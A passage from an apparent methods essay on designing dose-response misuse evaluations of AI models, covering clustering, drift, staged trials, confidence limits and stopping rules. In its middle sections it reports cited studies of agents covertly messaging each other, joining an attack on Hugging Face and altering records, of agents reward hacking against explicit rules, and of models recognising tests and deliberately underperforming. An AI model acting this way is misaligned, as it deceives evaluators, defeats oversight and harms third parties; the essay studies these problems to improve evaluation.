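This problem especially affects optimal designs because they put many trials at few levels. In the forty-trial example, the D-optimal design has 20 trials at each of two levels. If each level has only one task and ρ is 0.1, the standard error of the ED50 rises from 0.42 to about 0.71. An even spread over eleven levels, also with one task per level, has fewer than four runs per task on average, so its standard error rises only from 0.53 to about 0.60, which makes it the more precise design. With ten tasks at each level, the D-optimal design would have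 a standard error of 0.44 and would again be more precise than the even spread.

Using one task per level also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the level from the effect of the task. If the task at level 3 happens to be easy, the success rate there will be high, and the evaluator can't tell whether the task or the level of help caused it.

When the dose is the amount of information, the evaluator can run the same tasks at every level. An easy task then raises success at every level, so it distorts the comparison between levels less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing for comparing two models. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks and there is no other noise, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but its formula implies a half.) Pairing helps less with estimating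 the threshold itself, which still depends on how hard the chosen tasks typically are.

An evaluator who only wants to know about a fixed set of tasks can ignore the variation between tasks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, treating the prompts as fixed and their success rates as independent. After each run, its method picks the prompt expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than dividing them equally among the prompts. But a misuse evaluator usually wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test, and for that purpose, more runs on the same 15 or 27 tasks can't replace more tasks.

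### Agents that share information

Runs aren't independent if the agents can communicate, even when every run uses a different task. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

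Some agents with the same task formed teams. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the group. METR also found that agents had made small-scale changes to the record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These agents' scores no longer measure what one agent can do with a given amount of help. Teamwork can produce extra successes, sacrificed attempts produce extra failures, and altered records make both harder to check.

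Agents that share a message board form one cluster, which can greatly increase the standard error. If the results of 1,200 such agents had a correlation of only 0.01, they would provide about as much information as 92 independent runs. At a correlation of 0.1, that number would fall to about 10.

Experiments on cheating show that one agent's behaviour can change the results of many others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

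Suppose an evaluator counts such cheats as successes and runs two teams, only one of which happens to have an early cheater. That team might score above 90% and the other below 10%. The average would describe neither team, and treating each agent as a separate trial would make that average look far too precise. The team is the independent unit here, so the evaluator has only two observations.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiment had thousands of agents but little power to detect an effect of network layout, presumably because there were only 12 networks.

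Removing false successes from the scores isn't enough to stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The effect depends on the model, though. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

Information that leaks between levels also biases the curve. In the forty-trial example, the true success rates at the D-optimal levels are 17.6% and 82.4%. If a quarter of the agents at the lower level get the help meant for the upper level, the success rate at the lower level rises to 34%. With many trials, the fitted slope then falls from 1 to 0.72 and the estimated ED10 from 2.8 to 1.3. Running more trials would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

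In that case, the error makes the system look more dangerous than it is. Leaks in human trials usually have the opposite effect, because control participants who secretly use AI raise the control group's success rate and hide some of the uplift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said cheating is a bigger worry in these trials than in drug trials, where the control group would struggle to get the drug. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted occasionally using AI, and Hong and colleagues found that excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

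### Changes between stages

Drift moves the whole curve, as it may have done for the sea urchins. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The tools and instructions around a model can change too, and small edits can matter. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who weren't told this and had no earlier work to look at. The difference is 2.5 in log-odds, or two and a half levels on a curve with a slope of 1.

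Paskov and colleagues point out that a change during a trial needn't invalidate the comparison if it affects participants symmetrically. The trial then measures the effect of a changing system over that period. In Active Site's trial, participants with models gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. On the second day, staff also added an easier route past the first task because few people were passing it. Hong and colleagues randomised everyone in a single batch, so these changes reached all affected participants at the same time.

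In a staged trial, the same changes would have affected some levels more than others. Suppose the first stage tests level 5 and the second tests level 3. The slope is 1 throughout, but an update between the stages lowers the ED50 from 5 to 4. The evaluator sees about 50% success at level 5 and 27% at level 3, where the old version would have produced 12%. A single curve fitted to both results has a slope of 0.5 and an ED10 of 0.6. This estimate is too low for both versions, because the true ED10 was 2.8 before the update and 1.8 after it.

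Participants can change as well as models. They learn the task during a long trial, and a second cohort may have more experience of AI than the first. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Even a perfectly stable trial measures only how well today's users can exploit a model, not how dangerous that model will be in two years.

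Hong and colleagues tried to give participants a common starting point with four hours of AI training before randomisation. Among those given access to models, heavier use didn't significantly predict success in growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), which the team took as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. I think this evidence is weak because the interval is wide and participants chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Randomly assigning levels of access would be a fairer test.

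### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might underperform if it recognises that showing a dangerous ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal. The evaluator would then underestimate the misuse risk.

It is hard to measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked after an interaction, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested, unprompted, only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition had become less common.

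Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a special symbol to its answers whenever it recognised a test, and checked whether three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity could predict the symbol. None predicted it reliably. An evaluator therefore can't rely on current methods to identify the affected trials and discard them.

The evidence on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, Donnelly and colleagues inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, and report at most small effects on the models' answers across four benchmarks. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which awareness raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a safety benchmark.

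Some of the disagreement may come from what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. Models can also underperform deliberately under some conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026) presented ordinary data-analysis questions as a test of dangerous capabilities. A model underperformed on 43% of the questions, and on 96% after training on documents saying that high scores would lead to penalties. Researchers created that incentive on purpose, so the 96% figure shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

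If recognising a test affects success equally at every level, it mostly shifts the curve. For example, suppose a model recognises 45% of runs as tests and succeeds half as often in those runs. With a slope of 1 and a true ED50 of 5, the estimated ED20 would be about a third of a level too high. The curve's shape is more likely to be distorted if recognition varies with the level. A prompt with a detailed hint may look more like a test than a bare request, so success could level off or fall as help increases.

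### Remedies and what they cost

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs share a task | More tasks per level, fewer runs of each | Writing and checking the tasks |
| Agents or participants share information | Separate environments | More equipment and supervision |
| The model or its safeguards change | A pinned version | The developer's cooperation; results for an older system |
| Conditions change during a stage | Random order of levels | Staff must be ready to run any level at any time |
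| Conditions change between stages | Bridging trials and a batch effect | Fewer trials at the best levels; less precision |
| The model recognises the test | Realistic tasks in the same format at every level | More preparation, with no guarantee of success |
| Some dependence or drift remains | Wider intervals | A less definite answer |

Each agent should have a separate copy of everything it can write to, including caches and shared software services. The July agents had separate workspaces but communicated through a common software store. In Active Site's study with people, the two groups worked in different rooms. This made it harder to share advice, but any difference between the rooms could then look like an effect of AI. Using several rooms for each group would reduce this problem, if the budget allowed it.

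Vaid pinned OpenAI's models by fixing the version and settings in a file. This is straightforward for agent tests that take a few days. For a trial lasting months, the developer may have to promise to keep the old version running, and the results may arrive after most users have switched to a newer one. Pinning the model also does not prevent participants from getting better at using it.

Bridging trials repeat the same levels and tasks in every stage, so a change in their success rate is a direct sign of drift. Levels near 50% success are the most informative. With ten bridging trials in each stage, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.9 levels when the slope is 1. Detecting a shift of one level with 80% power would take about 63 bridging trials in each stage. That is practical with short agent runs, but in a human trial with forty participants, a few bridging trials would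 reveal only very large changes. In human trials, it also helps to send the model a fixed set of automated tasks every day, which would reveal a silent update to the model but not a change in the participants.

A batch effect corrects for drift in the analysis by letting each stage have its own curve position:

log-odds of success = β(x − μ) + δ × (1 in the second stage, 0 in the first)

Here δ is the shift in log-odds between stages, and the ED50 in the second stage is μ − δ/β. The evaluator should decide before the trials to include δ, because a shift large enough to matter will often go undetected in a small trial. The method assumes that drift moves the curve without changing its slope. If each stage tests only one level, the evaluator can't separate δ from the slope, but adding a bridging level solves this.

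With many batches, an evaluator can treat the shifts as random draws from a common distribution, as Vaid did when pooling results across experiments and models. Two stages are too few to estimate how much the shifts vary, so the evaluator has to estimate δ without constraints or assume a plausible range for it.

Intervals should reflect the clustering too. The usual correction multiplies their width by the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes an interval about 22% wider. With few tasks, even the corrected interval is too narrow. For five tasks, for example, a 95% interval based on the task averages should extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal-theory intervals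 for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The evaluator can allow for drift that the analysis can't estimate by adding a term for it to the variance. If the standard error is 0.63 levels and earlier updates typically moved the threshold by half a level, the combined standard error is √(0.63² + 0.5²), or about 0.80 levels. More trials would reduce only the first term.

### When a single batch is better

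Staging is useful only if the first stage still helps the evaluator choose levels for the second. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the ED10 of the curve with an ED50 of 5 and a slope of 1. The first stage spreads 20 trials evenly from 0 to 10, and the second puts 20 trials at level 3, close to the true ED10 of 2.8. The table gives approximate standard errors for this plan and for a single batch of 40 trials.

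| Plan | Standard error of the ED10 |
|---|---|
| Two stages, no drift and no batch effect | 0.63 |
| Two stages, no drift but a batch effect in the model | 0.70 |
| One batch of 40, spread evenly | 0.85 |

Including a batch effect in the model reduces precision by only about a tenth here, a small loss for protection against drift. However, if the curve moves, level 3 is no longer the right place for the second stage. Staging loses its advantage over a single batch if the ED50 falls by about one and a half levels between stages, or rises by only about half a level. A rise does more harm because almost every trial at level 3 then fails. These figures assume that the first stage led the evaluator to the best level, so in practice staging would lose its advantage after somewhat smaller shifts.

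Such shifts are unlikely when agents run on a pinned model version and the stages are a day or two apart, so staging remains the better choice there. A single batch makes the most sense in human trials that last for months, when the evaluator can't pin the model or expects participants' skill with AI to change between cohorts. A single batch is also safer when the second cohort could learn about the tasks from the first.

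An evaluator who gives up staging should randomly assign participants to a control group and several widely spaced levels, and test all the groups over the same period. A small pilot can still show whether the task is far too easy or too hard. If the system changes between the pilot and the main trial, the evaluator should leave the pilot's results out of the final curve.

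## A staged plan worked through with forty trials

Suppose a company wants to decide how many hours a day unvetted new users may work with a model. Its evaluator has a stand-in task and a budget for forty novices. Each novice works for eight hours, and the dose is the number of whole hours with access to the model, from 0 to 8, which gives nine levels. The threshold is the ED20. Each participant gets a different version of the task, and the company keeps the model unchanged during the two weeks of trials. The evaluator can therefore start by treating the results as independent trials from one curve.

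### The first twenty trials

In stage one, the evaluator tests four participants at each of levels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the numbers who succeed are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The evaluator can fit a logistic curve because the data overlap, with one person succeeding at level 2 and another failing at level 6.

The results are symmetrical around level 4, so the ED50 is 4. To find the slope, the evaluator weights the successes at each level by the distance from 4. The observed total is 1 × (−2) + 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20. The best-fitting curve is the one that predicts the same total:

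4 × [−4p(0) − 2p(2) + 2p(6) + 4p(8)] = 20

A slope of 0.79 solves this equation. The ED20 is then 4 − 1.386 / 0.794, or 2.25 hours.

Its variance is 1.16, with 0.65 from uncertainty about the ED50 and 0.51 from uncertainty about the slope, so its standard error is 1.08 hours. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 2.25 − 1.645 × 1.08, or about half an hour, so a cautious company could not yet allow even one hour of access.

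### Three ways to use the other twenty

Assuming the fitted curve is right, the evaluator can predict how precise the estimate will be after any second stage by adding the information from the new trials to that from the old ones.

| Next twenty trials | Expected standard error of the ED20 | Expected lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the grid: four each at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| All at level 2 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
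| Guarded: 3 at level 0, 7 at level 2, 7 at level 3, 3 at level 8 | 0.65 | 1.2 |

Putting everyone at level 2 is the most precise of the three designs because level 2 is close to the estimated ED20. The guarded design has a variance of 0.42 instead of 0.35, about a fifth more, and its twenty trials give about as much information as fifteen at level 2. The increase in variance depends on the true curve. It is 22% if the ED50 is 3, but only 6% if the ED50 is 5, because level 3 is then closer to the ED20 than level 2 is.

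In return, the evaluator can test whether the curve predicts success at level 3, where nobody worked in the first stage. Repeating earlier trials at levels 0 and 8, the ends of the curve, may also reveal a change in the participants, the task or the model.

The evaluator should decide in advance which results would cast doubt on the fitted curve. A sensible threshold is two or more successes among the three people at level 0, or two or more failures among the three at level 8. If the curve is right, each of these has a probability of about 0.5%. A threshold of one unexpected result would be too sensitive, because it would be met about 12% of the time at each end even if the curve were right. However, three trials can detect only large changes. If the success rate at level 8 had fallen from 96% to 50%, the change would still go undetected half the time.

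### A result that fits and a result that doesn't

The table shows two possible outcomes of the guarded second stage. They differ only at level 8.

| Level | Stage one | Expected in stage two | Outcome that fits | Outcome that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 4 | 0.1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 1.2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | No trials | 2.2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 8 | 4 of 4 | 2.9 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

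In the outcome that fits, every count is as close to the prediction as a whole number can be. The evaluator then fits one curve to all forty results. The slope rises slightly to 0.88, the ED50 stays at 4.0, and the ED20 is 2.44 with a standard error of 0.59. The evaluator should also try other curve shapes. The ED20 is 2.4 with a curve based on the normal distribution and 2.6 with one based on the Cauchy distribution, so here the choice of formula matters much less than sampling error.

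In the other outcome, nobody at level 8 succeeds. Under the fitted curve, the probability of this is about 1 in 15,000. That figure relies too heavily on the curve, since only four earlier trials were run at level 8. But even without the curve, four successes and three failures would split this way by chance only once in 35 times.

If the evaluator fitted one curve to all forty results anyway, the slope would halve to 0.40 and the standard error would rise to 1.17, higher than after twenty trials. The ED20 would be 2.2, almost the same as after the first stage, so the evaluator could not detect the problem from that estimate alone.

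The evaluator should next check the records of the three failures for a cause. If all three involved the same broken task, the evaluator can repair it and repeat those trials. If the model has started to refuse more requests, the first-stage results describe an older system, and the new one needs its own search. If the records show no cause, the evaluator can run a new batch of trials at levels 4, 6 and 8, testing all three levels on the same days, to see whether success really falls with long access. Until then, the company should not rely on the curve to allow any access.

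### From an estimate to a rule about access

If the forty results fit the curve, the best estimate of the ED20 is 2.44 hours. A company that allowed two hours on this basis would take a large risk, because the true ED20 could easily be lower than two.

The right amount of caution depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let M be the cost of allowing a level that is really above the threshold, F the cost of forbidding one that is really below it, and P the probability that the level is above the threshold. Forbidding the level has the lower expected cost when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means

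P > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should forbid any level with more than a 5% chance of being above the threshold. This is roughly the same as acting on a one-sided 95% lower limit, if the company treats confidence as probability.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Acceptable chance of missing it | Lower limit on the ED20 | Access allowed |
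|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.4 hours | 2 hours |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.4 hours | None |

Each limit in the last three rows is the lowest ED20 for which some curve still fits the data acceptably. The simpler formula, 2.44 − 1.645 × 0.59, gives 1.5 hours instead of 1.2 at the 5% level. It is too optimistic here because the uncertainty is lopsided. If the true curve is much shallower than the fitted one, its lower end extends to much lower doses.

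Food safety regulators already use lower limits in this way. In 2005, the European Food Safety Authority recommended using the 95% lower limit on the dose that causes a 10% increase in tumours (Committee on Toxicity, *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*). In its current guidance, the authority prefers such limits to the older practice of taking the highest dose at which a study found no significant effect (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). Small or insensitive studies tend to miss effects, so the older practice usually produces higher "safe" doses from them.

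The older rule works badly on the forty trials. It would approve level 4, which is four hours of access, even though two of the four participants at that level succeeded and none of the seven without access did. An exact test gives an 11% chance of a difference at least that large if access has no effect, so the increase is not statistically significant. The first significant increase is at level 6.

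A lower confidence limit allows only for sampling error. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, also calls for a safety margin to cover later improvements in capability and any abilities the testers may have failed to bring out, but it sets no figure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers may also try harder than testers. If better prompting doubled the odds of success at every level, the ED20 would fall by ln(2) / 0.88, or about 0.8 hours, and the lower limit would fall from 1.2 hours to 0.4. With a margin for that, the forty trials don't justify even one hour of access.

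They also include no trials at level 1. The case for allowing one hour depends on the fitted curve, which predicts a success rate of about 7% at that level. Without the curve, the evaluator can assume only that more access never lowers the success rate. Four of the 18 people at levels 2 and 3 succeeded, so the rate at level 1 could be as high as 44%.

### What a run of failures can establish

Testing level 1 directly would avoid this dependence on the curve. If n independent trials all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 trials this limit is 13.9%, so the true rate could be nearly one in seven even if every trial fails.

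*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing AI evaluators, applies this reasoning to false alarms. A check on 20 components produced no false alarms, which gives the same limit of 13.9%. The protocol had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, so the result counted as a pass, but only for components like those checked.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed, all failures |
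|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare but severe harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes too large to be practical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which seeing no harm is not informative evidence of safety. That rate depends on the scoring rule, so also counting near misses can make a test feasible again. In the stand-in task, the evaluator could count everyone who completes all but the last step, although the limit would then apply to that outcome and not to full success.

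The formula also assumes independent trials. If the 20 runs share a task and provide only as much information as about seven independent ones, as in the earlier example of clustering, the upper limit rises to about 35%. Even a rate of 13.9% gives someone with five independent attempts a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies such limits for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that the limits hold only under assumptions the audit doesn't test, and that the number of attempts judged safe can change substantially when those assumptions change.

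A test at level 1 should also allow for one or two successes. If the true rate there is 7%, as the curve predicts, 20 trials have only about a one-in-four chance of producing no successes. One success in 22 trials still gives an upper limit just below 20%. A plan with 22 participants, allowing one success, would pass about 57% of the time, compared with 39% for a plan with 14 participants, allowing none.

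### When to stop

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose the true success rate at some level is 20%. An evaluator who calculates the ordinary 95% upper limit once, after a fixed number of trials, has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 20%. If the evaluator calculates the limit after each of forty trials and stops the first time it falls below 20%, the chance of that error is about 10%, and it keeps growing with more trials.

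There are limits that remain valid however often the evaluator looks, but some are very wide. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose half-width after n trials, at 95% confidence, is

√(ln(40 × log₂(2n)) / (2n))

After 20 trials this is 37 percentage points. An evaluator using it would need 71 failures in a row, instead of 14, to rule out a success rate of 20%.

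*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a better choice for small samples. Its simplest test keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test whether a success rate is below 20%, the evaluator can compare 20% with a lower rate, such as 5%. Each failure then multiplies the score by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and each success multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. If the true rate is 20% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop when it does and conclude that the rate is below 20%. Reaching 20 takes 18 failures in a row, only four more than the fixed-size test requires. One success along the way raises the number of failures needed by about eight.

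Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, describe another way to stop early when an evaluator has already planned a test of fixed size. After each result, the evaluator calculates how likely the full test is to reject the null hypothesis, assuming the null holds for the remaining trials, and can stop once that probability is high enough.

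These tests suit agent runs that arrive one at a time at a single level, but they don't correct for a biased choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who searches for weak spots can prove that one exists, but can't use the same results to estimate average performance. An evaluator who picks the tasks that look easiest for the model therefore can't use the results to estimate the ED20.

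In the trial with forty novices, the evaluator looks at the results only once before the end, mainly to choose levels, so a few simple rules are enough.

| After | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | The data don't overlap | Run a second search batch |
| Stage one | Two or more of four succeed at level 0 | Choose a harder task |
| Stage one | At most one of four succeeds at level 8 | Choose an easier task or record partial progress |
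| Stage two | The alarm at level 0 or 8 goes off | Find the cause before fitting one curve |
| Stage two | Another batch is unlikely to change the decision | Stop |

The last rule applies in the outcome that fits. Twenty more people at level 2 would lower the standard error from 0.59 to about 0.44. The lower limit would be about 1.7 hours by the simpler formula, so the company could still allow only one hour of access. If the estimate stayed at 2.44 hours, the company would need about a hundred more participants at level 2 to justify two hours. It would do better to spend the extra money on testing level 1 directly.

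### How much staging saves

Repeating the grid until it matched the precision of the guarded design would take about 55 participants in total, so the staged plan uses a little over a quarter fewer participants. Putting the whole second stage at level 2 would save about 40%, but would leave out the checks. Both figures assume that the first stage found roughly the right curve.

The sequential Bayesian method of Kher and colleagues is an example of how to allocate agent runs when they are the main expense. It estimates how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen cut-off, and uses few further runs on prompts that are clearly above or below it.

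The method saved 43–44% of runs on two agent benchmarks. On one of them, GAIA, it came within half a question of its final estimate after about 8 runs per question, compared with 14 when every question got the same number of runs. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved nothing when the cut-off was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly all of the requests nearly every time, so almost every prompt needed many runs to show that its rate was above 95%. With cut-offs of 80% or lower, a few runs were enough for most prompts, and the method saved 54–84%.

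These savings are measured against the estimate that the adaptive method would reach after using every stored run. Kher and colleagues also compared the results with a plain count of the prompts whose observed success rate was above the cut-off. After an average of ten runs per prompt on the agent benchmarks, equal testing had 3.0 and 3.4 times the error of the adaptive method when measured against that final estimate, but only 1.02 and 1.11 times when measured against the plain count. The plain count is noisy because it rests on 20 runs per prompt. Still, the comparisons show that the adaptive method reaches its own final estimate sooner, and provide much less evidence about whether that estimate is closer to the truth.

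Stopping early can remove a larger share of trials when the original plan includes more than it needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the software removed 57–97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch expects smaller reductions in leaner designs, and a plan with forty trials has very little to cut.

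When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide as calculated, so that testing continues long enough for rare successes to appear. This rule is worth copying in any misuse evaluation. However, in one simulation, the software's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch warns that drift or an adaptive choice of test items can invalidate the decision to stop.

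### What to fix in advance and what to report

The decision table shows why the evaluator should write down the rules before the first trial. Someone who has seen the results could get two hours, one hour or no access just by changing the penalty for a missed danger. The evaluator should fix that penalty, the safety margin, the task, the scoring rule and the threshold. The plan should also name the model version, the levels in the first stage, the rule for choosing later levels, the alarm, the formulas for the curve and the maximum number of trials.

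The report should give the number of trials, successes and refusals at each level, separately for each stage, so that readers can fit their own curves and look for drift. Paskov and colleagues found that teams did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons, and that published studies often leave out important details of their methods. A team that keeps its task secret can still publish these counts, because they reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack.

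The estimate should be reported with both limits of its interval. In the example, the ED20 is 2.4 hours, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 3.3 hours. More and colleagues also recommend reporting the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one, here about 2.8, as a measure of the dose's uncertainty. The ratio is meaningful for hours of access, but not for levels that are only ordered.

Under the code of practice, companies should explain why they consider a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. For this trial, those conditions would include a new model version, weaker safeguards, or users who are much better at working with AI than the forty novices were. Companies should also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The evaluator could add the full records of the only two people who succeeded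 at level 2 or below, because the estimated threshold depends heavily on their results.
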